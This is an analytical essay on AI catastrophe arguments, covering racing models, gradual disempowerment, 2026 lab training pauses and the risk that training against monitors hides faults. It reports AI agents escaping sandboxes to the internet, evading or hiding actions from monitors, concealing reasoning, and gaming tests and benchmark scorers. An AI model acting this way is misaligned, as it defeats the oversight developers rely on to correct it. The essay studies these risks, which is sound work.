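*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a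 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose total safety, there is no risk and each has a 50 percent chance of building a successful AI. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, and its chance of building a successful AI rises to about 54 percent. The other team has the same reason to cut its precautions, and each cut gives the first team a reason to cut further.

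The two teams stop when both have reached 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5 percent of the time, but it would succeed only 24 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if it stayed at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 50 percent, and each team is half as likely to succeed as it was when both were careful.

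With n teams, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se. The cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if this is more than 1. Teams therefore take more care when they mind less about losing. They take less care when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its AI dangerous. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which also makes the race safer.

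Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones gamble. In the two-team example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.1, which it prefers to losing, so the leader has to come down to 0.2. These are the risks of disaster that follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

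| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, and it is awkward for policy because secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

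### How much of fast takeoff the model keeps

The model describes a single race for a single prize, which suits a world where the first powerful AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If progress is gradual, coming second is less of a loss, because a company that releases a similar system six months late can still sell it. In the model, a smaller loss from coming second is like lower enmity, which reduces the risk, though two teams that know their own capabilities still face a risk of 42 or 56 percent when enmity (e) is 0.5.

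Gradual progress also means many races instead of one, and their risks add up, as they do with repeated critical tries. Without fast takeoff, each race has lower stakes, but companies have more chances to skimp on safety, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

The model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe their AI is and can make it completely safe by giving up enough speed, whereas real developers may be overconfident or may not know how to repair a fault. The teams can't make binding agreements and no government can regulate them, so the model describes what happens if nobody coordinates. That is a reason to try coordinating, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

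### Goals that people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes two ways to lose control when AI is widely deployed. The first arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, so measurable proxies come to guide more and more decisions. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes, for example, might end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.

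For a while people notice such problems and choose better proxies. But as the system becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Competition matters most when somebody tries to stop the process. Christiano expects that some states may "really put on the brakes" but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In this scenario competition puts anyone who tries to correct the original fault at a disadvantage, though it doesn't cause the fault.

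In the second scenario, training produces some systems that, like schemers, behave well to gain influence, so choosing the systems that seem best behaved doesn't remove them. People correct small failures, perhaps so successfully that no medium-sized failure ever alarms them. Eventually a war, cyberattack or natural disaster sets off many failures at once, and society depends too heavily on automation to recover.

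Christiano thought that faster progress would make both problems worse, but he was worried even if they took several years to develop. He presented them as consequences of failing to make AI systems try to do what their users want. The two problems therefore support the claim that competition makes misalignment more dangerous, but not that competition is enough without misalignment. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he also told an audience that he could drop almost any single point in his talk and some risk would remain.

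### Companies that no longer need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch emphasized competition itself in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A multipolar world has several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, which pushes them to automate too. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and electricity, until they need nothing from anyone else. People receive cheap goods, and regulators can't show any harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Production then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

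Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the last version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant: the group will get there even if one member wanders off for a while. Aligning or shutting down one company's system might achieve little, because another company would take its place. He thinks this could happen at any takeoff speed, and includes a fast version that takes little more than a year.

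*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of why such an economy would stop serving people. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it, so companies have to make what ordinary people want. If AI did the work, people would lose most of their income from labour and, with it, their influence over what companies produce.

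Several pressures push companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly than its rivals. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employing people also brings taxes and regulations that mostly don't apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so employers may run short of skilled workers and turn to AI sooner than they otherwise would.

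States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep spreading the ideology.

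Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment is plainly a catastrophe. Relative disempowerment would be one only if losing control of the future is catastrophic even for people who live well. Carlsmith's last premise includes that claim, which the superforecasters doubted.

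Kulveit and colleagues' argument for permanent disempowerment is weakest on ownership. People who own shares in AI companies could keep an income and some control after they stop working, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution might keep people wealthy. Their conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that ownership would stop giving people real control. This could happen, since property rights depend on states that might no longer need their citizens, but it would require both the state and the economy to fail people.

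### Whether owners would notice and coordinate

AI systems that did what their owners wanted might warn those owners of danger. One critic of Critch's story asked why an aligned chief executive, human or artificial, wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned systems would work to secure them. The critic also pointed out that the companies in the story pursue objectives hidden in opaque networks of parameters that were tuned to produce good business results, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

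Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first the automated executive meets with the board to check its decisions. The board then realizes that these meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to hold fewer, even though the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every company's board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this. Small concessions like this can add up. If each round left boards with 99 percent of their previous influence, they would have only 37 percent of their original influence after a hundred rounds.

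The critic replied that looking after people would take very little of an efficient economy's output, so competition shouldn't eliminate it. This depends on how much growth companies would give up. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while another gives people 1 percent of what it could have reinvested and grows by 9.9 percent. After a century, the second company is still 91 percent as large as the first. But if requiring human approval of important decisions cut a company's growth to 5 percent, after fifty years it would be only about a tenth as large as the company growing by 10 percent. Competition is therefore a greater threat to human supervision than to human welfare. Supervision matters most when AI systems are not fully aligned, so even the stronger claim, that competition threatens supervision, depends partly on alignment being hard.

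Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. People could try to use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. If that worked, the companies would become richer still. Christiano similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, will oppose going back.

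Both answers are more persuasive about the late stages than the early ones. At present people still earn most of the income, cast all the votes and serve in the armies, so they can intervene, and gradual progress gives them more time to do so. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If companies or governments can interrupt progress while they still have control, anyone making the argument has to explain why they would not do so, or why they would resume too soon. The events of 2026 provide some evidence about this.

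### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have safety policies that take competition into account. In April 2025, as TechCrunch reported, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

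In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the size of the leading team's lead limits how much safety it can choose. The change is good evidence that competition weakens commitments, but weaker evidence about what the company would do with a system it knew to be dangerous, since a company can be more careful than its policy requires.

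Employees of frontier AI companies have also described this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories know these companies from the inside, but employees who felt the pressure most also had the most reason to sign.

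### The pauses

Events over the summer contradicted the strongest version of the premise, that competition always forces companies to continue. After the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which is estimated to require about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. It held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In the same month, Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

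OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

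These decisions show that companies sometimes accept delay, including the loss of a product launch, for the sake of safety. But the pauses in training were partial and lasted only days or weeks. OpenAI has written that the August pause "did not halt all research". A company can pause for less time than its lead without falling behind, so these cases are weak evidence of what it would do if repairs took a year. The companies also had selfish reasons to act, because agents that break into other organizations expose their developer to lawsuits and regulation. A few short pauses are also compatible with the racing model, in which teams take too few precautions but still take some, because a disaster would hurt them too.

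The next pause was harder to explain as damage control. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

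Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier and might have been expected to avoid bad news for investors. Its share price rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. But a broker also issued a favourable rating that day and the shares joined a major index, so we can't infer that investors welcomed the delay. UA.News also quotes an editor at Semafor who argues that slowing down suits the laboratories, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. If he is right, these companies gave up less than it seems, and their restraint is weaker evidence of how they would behave if safety were really expensive.

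### Slowing down together

A company that would fall behind by pausing alone might be glad to pause if its rivals did too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, but it is what we would expect if the companies felt trapped in a race that none of them wanted. It also counts against the idea that rivals can't even agree on the problem.

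On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that expected its rivals to cheat would have much the same incentives as before. Outside auditors could still help by checking a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable its systems are. In the racing model, knowledge of capabilities makes teams take more risks.

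Competition law is a further obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed auditors, with power to block the release of a dangerous model. He also proposed a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

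Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied within hours with a plan for a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work at one level before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, which would lose orders in a slowdown, disagreed that the industry needs one. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposals, but any limits that reduced the danger of a race would also bind its rivals.

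None of this tests "Gradual Disempowerment" very directly. Delaying a new model by six weeks doesn't give anyone's job back or slow the spread of the models that companies already use. Better evidence would be whether firms and governments kept people in charge of important decisions when doing so put them at a real disadvantage, and whether they continued after their rivals had stopped.

The pauses are relevant to the risk from misaligned systems, but in most cases a company paused because it had seen something go wrong, and it is less certain to see the next fault. If its monitors detect nothing unusual, it has no reason to pause, even if it faces little competition. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds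 of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

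## Whether training against oversight hides faults or removes them

A company whose monitors detect nothing unusual may have a safe system, or may have trained the system to avoid whatever the monitors check for. Training against oversight means using the results of a behaviour check as a training target. Suppose a monitor flags coding agents that cheat by rewriting their tests, and the developer deducts reward for each flag. An agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating in a way the monitor misses. Both earn the same reward, so the penalty doesn't favour honesty over undetected cheating, just as the reward in CoinRun didn't favour seeking the coin over running to the right.

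The modest version of the premise is that training against a check selects systems for passing it, so passing stops being good evidence of safety. The strong version is that the training is inherently dangerous because it produces systems whose faults people can no longer see. The modest version can be true even if the training makes every system safer.

### Goodhart's law

Both versions draw on Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People now usually say that once a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

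In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which a proxy can fail under this kind of pressure:

- Regressional: the proxy is what we want plus some noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the familiar range but not far outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs and worse after that.
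- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together only because something else affects both. Well-informed answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed.
- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy, as the rat catchers did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to study a benchmark's scorer are a more recent case.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the mildest. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores four points above average has a true quality two points above average, on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still predicts higher quality. If safety monitors failed only in this way, training against them would always help somewhat.

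The strong version therefore depends on extremal or adversarial failure. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes two causes of extremal failure. The proxy may omit a factor that comes to dominate after optimization, or optimization may create conditions in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

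In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Further optimization is useless if such errors are rare enough, and harmful if they are more common. A monitor with many small blind spots may therefore be a safer training target than one that is usually exact but occasionally makes a very large error.

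### How far developers can push a proxy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimize answers against its predictions. The researchers needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

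In the simplest method, best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The true reward first rose and then fell, following the curve

R = d(a − bd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the optimized system's behavior differs from the starting model's. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, true reward peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10.

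| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

The experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, so the last two rows only illustrate the formula. Reinforcement learning moves a system much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection can, and its results fitted a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b log d).

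Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure alone would let the true reward keep rising. Larger reward models lowered b, which made the decline gentler. They also calculated the effect of periodically collecting fresh human feedback and training a new reward model. With k rounds instead of one, the final true reward would rise by bd log k, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. This repeated retraining resembles the remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted values, where people keep replacing the proxy.

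The work provides much less evidence about adversarial failure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Their "true" reward also came from another model, so the experiments leave out cases where human judges are mistaken.

Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the explicit proxy doesn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of human feedback matters. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with

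√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. In their tests, which raised M from 600 to 300,000, the square root of log M explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best reward, though a plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest reward model. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40 percent. More human feedback makes a proxy safer to optimize, but the gains shrink quickly.

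These experiments measured the quality of answers, not whether a system was hiding anything. They support the modest version well, because they show that a score kept rising after it stopped reflecting what people want. They are only indirect evidence for the strong version.

### A hundred thousand possible systems

An invented example shows how the two versions differ. Suppose a training method could produce any of 100,000 systems, of which 1 percent have faults a check would catch and 0.1 percent have faults it would miss. Training against the check then removes 99 percent of the visible faults and leaves the hidden ones unchanged. In the last column of the table, a tenth of the faults that the check no longer catches are instead hidden rather than removed.

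| | Before training | Visible faults removed | A tenth of them hidden instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 100 | 100 | 199 |
| Total | 1,100 | 110 | 209 |
| Hidden share of all faults | 9% | 91% | 95% |
| Chance that a system is faulty if it passes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

When training removes visible faults rather than hiding them, the total number of faults falls tenfold and the hidden share rises from 9 to 91 percent. The share rises only because fewer visible faults remain; the number of hidden faults hasn't changed. A developer who says the training worked can therefore agree with a critic who says that nearly every remaining fault is one nobody will catch.

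In this example, training removes most of the faults, but the check also loses most of its value as evidence. Before training, a system picked at random has a 1.1 percent chance of being faulty, and one that passes the check has a 0.1 percent chance. After training, the chance is 0.11 percent for a system picked at random and 0.10 percent for one that passes.

In the last column, the total still falls more than fivefold, but a system that passes is twice as likely to be faulty as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse hidden faults are. Let h be the proportion of vanished faults that have only become hidden, and suppose that a hidden fault does w times as much harm as a visible one. Training against the check then does more harm than good if

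hw > 1.

If a hidden fault does ten times as much harm as a visible one, because nobody corrects it before deployment, the training does more harm than good when more than a tenth of the faults that are no longer detected were hidden rather than removed. If the developer would have discarded every system that failed the check, visible faults would have done no harm, so hiding any fault would increase the harm.

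So the strong version can be true of only some such training. The experiments on trained goals suggest that h lies between zero and one. Chen's retrained models also improved on tests that the agents had never seen, so retraining had removed at least part of the fault. After training on good conversations, some of Dubiński's models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like code. Neither study measured h for a safety monitor, and h probably varies a great deal with the check and with how hard the developer trains against it.

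### Written reasoning

Developers most want to protect their ability to check a model by reading its written reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

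Reading an agent's reasoning is valuable because its actions alone are becoming harder to judge. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to cheat as the company increased reinforcement learning.

OpenAI found that naively penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating doesn't work. Some researchers still defend milder forms of this training, such as penalizing a model for using words in ways people can't follow. That might make reasoning easier to monitor, which is another reason to doubt that all training against oversight is dangerous. The risk is greatest when training penalizes the evidence that monitors need.

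Developers therefore try to keep written reasoning away from the reward, but they don't always succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood also lists two other incidents. So a company can believe its check is independent when it isn't, though exposure doesn't prove that any model learned to conceal its reasoning.

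Early in 2026 the evidence on concealment was fairly reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on tests of whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in it. The best model succeeded 36.1 percent of the time and most succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 to 69.3 percent when the instructions concerned their final answers. Models with so little control over the words in their reasoning would probably struggle to conceal a plan there.

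GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the model in September 2026, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

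OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra could be misbehaving half as often, or monitors could be catching half as large a share of its misbehaviour. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope, and those tests depend more on what a model does than on what it writes. But the drop in flags is weaker evidence of better alignment because monitorability has also fallen.

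None of this shows that training against a check caused the change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes another possible cause, looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so they can do more of their work without writing it down. The experts Fortune consulted worried mainly about the precedent, and Kokotajlo said that others might go further in this direction even if OpenAI did not. Written reasoning could therefore become a poor check even if every developer kept it out of training.

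### Checks kept out of training

One reply to the premise is that developers can train against one check and keep another in reserve. The reserved check would still be informative after training, because the systems have not been selected for passing it. If it caught half of the hidden faults in the example, all of which the first check had missed, it would cut the chance that a system is faulty from 0.1 to about 0.05 percent.

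This works only if the two checks miss different things. Two monitors that read the same written reasoning would both miss a plan omitted from it. OpenAI concludes from Astra's results that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, start from the point that models can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. They try to measure how strongly a model seeks reward by giving it contrasting beliefs, instead of asking it or reading its explanation.

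A check kept out of training also loses value each time developers act on its results. Suppose a company makes ten versions of a system, all with the same hidden fault, and each version has an independent 50 percent chance of passing an audit. If the company releases the first version that passes, the chance that it releases a faulty system is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. Choosing among versions this way, as in best-of-n selection, has much the same effect as training on the audit. The company could avoid most of this by looking for the cause of a failed audit instead of trying another version. Reinforcement learning applies far more selection pressure than ten attempts do, so a check kept out of training should still stay useful much longer than one used as a reward.

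Adding checks can help even when they become targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics at once. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that had to sort items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised its coherence score by making the groups ever finer, until the deepest levels contained single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers stopped this by limiting the number of levels and adding another measure. They then found that no run met all three of their usability criteria, in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations. This revealed a conflict between the goals that hadn't been visible from the single score. However, this agent wasn't trying to hide anything, and extra metrics would help less against a system that was.

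Outsiders can provide a check that developers don't control. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at the company. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. These are close to the two facts the strong version depends on. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

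### Why gradual progress may not reveal faults

Experience in 2026 partly supports the hope that developers will learn from the visible failures of weaker systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests didn't cover. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for deploying systems in stages. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

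OpenAI is right that staged use revealed faults, and it revealed them before the model reached the public. Mowshowitz's warning applies if the company then trains on the same kinds of failure that its new tests measure. In that case, a later model's good results will mostly show that the training worked on those failures. Evidence about other faults has to come from elsewhere, and a string of successful repairs could make developers overconfident.

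Training against oversight is one reason developers might learn less from gradual progress than they expect. Bostrom's treacherous turn is another, but it applies only to systems that deliberately hide their goals. Training can hide a fault in a system without such a plan, because it rewards whatever the check misses. In the earlier model with five generations of AI, the risk from a shared flaw was 5 percent if developers found it early and 50 percent if they didn't. If training hid the flaw one time in five, the risk would be 14 percent.

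Unlike the other premises, this one matters more when takeoff is slow. If takeoff lasted days, nobody would have time to repair even a visible fault, so a hidden fault would be hardly any worse than a visible one, and w would be close to one. When developers have years, they can repair most of the faults they see, so hidden faults account for much more of the remaining danger.

The premise can't support the conclusion alone, since it doesn't explain where the faults come from or why they would be disastrous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a proxy's failure doesn't establish an existential outcome without a further argument that the harm would be permanent and that people couldn't recover. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats it as a separate problem to find models that would help determine whether Goodhart's law could operate on that scale. Gao's curves for chatbot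 answers were not designed for that purpose.

The danger also depends on developers' choices. They can leave some checks out of training, and they can look for the cause of a failure instead of penalizing its symptoms. Finding the cause takes longer, though, and a company whose rival is three months behind may just penalize the symptoms.

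## Which premises the conclusion can lose

None of the six premises leads to catastrophe on its own. We can find out how much each one contributes by supposing it is false, keeping the rest, and looking at the danger that remains.

### Removing one premise at a time

Fragility of value is the easiest premise to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares now expect large errors in an AI's values rather than small ones, and the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on what AI systems value.

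Most versions of the argument could also do without the premise that developers train AI systems to pass oversight checks. Developers who kept every check out of training would have better evidence about their systems. But the checks could still miss faults, and a system that planned to take over might hide its plan even if nobody had trained it to pass the checks.

The case for catastrophe depends more on whether practice on weaker systems can prepare developers for dangerous ones. If it can, Yudkowsky and Soares have much less reason to call catastrophe almost certain. Some risk would remain, because a company under pressure from rivals might not apply what it had learned.

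Without competitive pressure, developers could wait until they believed a system was safe. They might still be wrong, but gradual disempowerment would become much less likely, because a company that kept people in charge would no longer fall behind for doing so.

If AI systems had no tendency to seek power, a misaligned one might do its work badly, but it would have little reason to resist correction. People could still give up control by relying on systems that pursue measurable proxies, or by replacing workers and officials with AI to keep up with rivals.

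If alignment were easy, any developer who wanted to could build a system with the intended goals, and takeover by misaligned AI would be unlikely, but other dangers would remain. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 percent, and the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, takeover included, at about 50 percent. The difference includes people using AI to seize power, which is a separate danger from humanity as a whole losing control.

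### What each restatement requires

In the table below, a premise is required if the writer's conclusion would fail without it, helpful if it only makes the conclusion more likely, and unused if removing it would change almost nothing. Christiano has two rows because his two scenarios need different premises.

| Restatement | Only one chance | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Fragility of value | Competition | Training against oversight |
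|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Required | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Carlsmith | Helpful | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Christiano: measurable proxies | Unused | Required | Unused | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | Helpful | Required | Required | Unused | Helpful | Required |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Unused | Helpful | Unused | Unused | Required | Unused |

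Yudkowsky and Soares need the premise that there is only one chance because they claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. Carlsmith's much lower estimate doesn't depend on it, since his premises allow for many failures that people correct.

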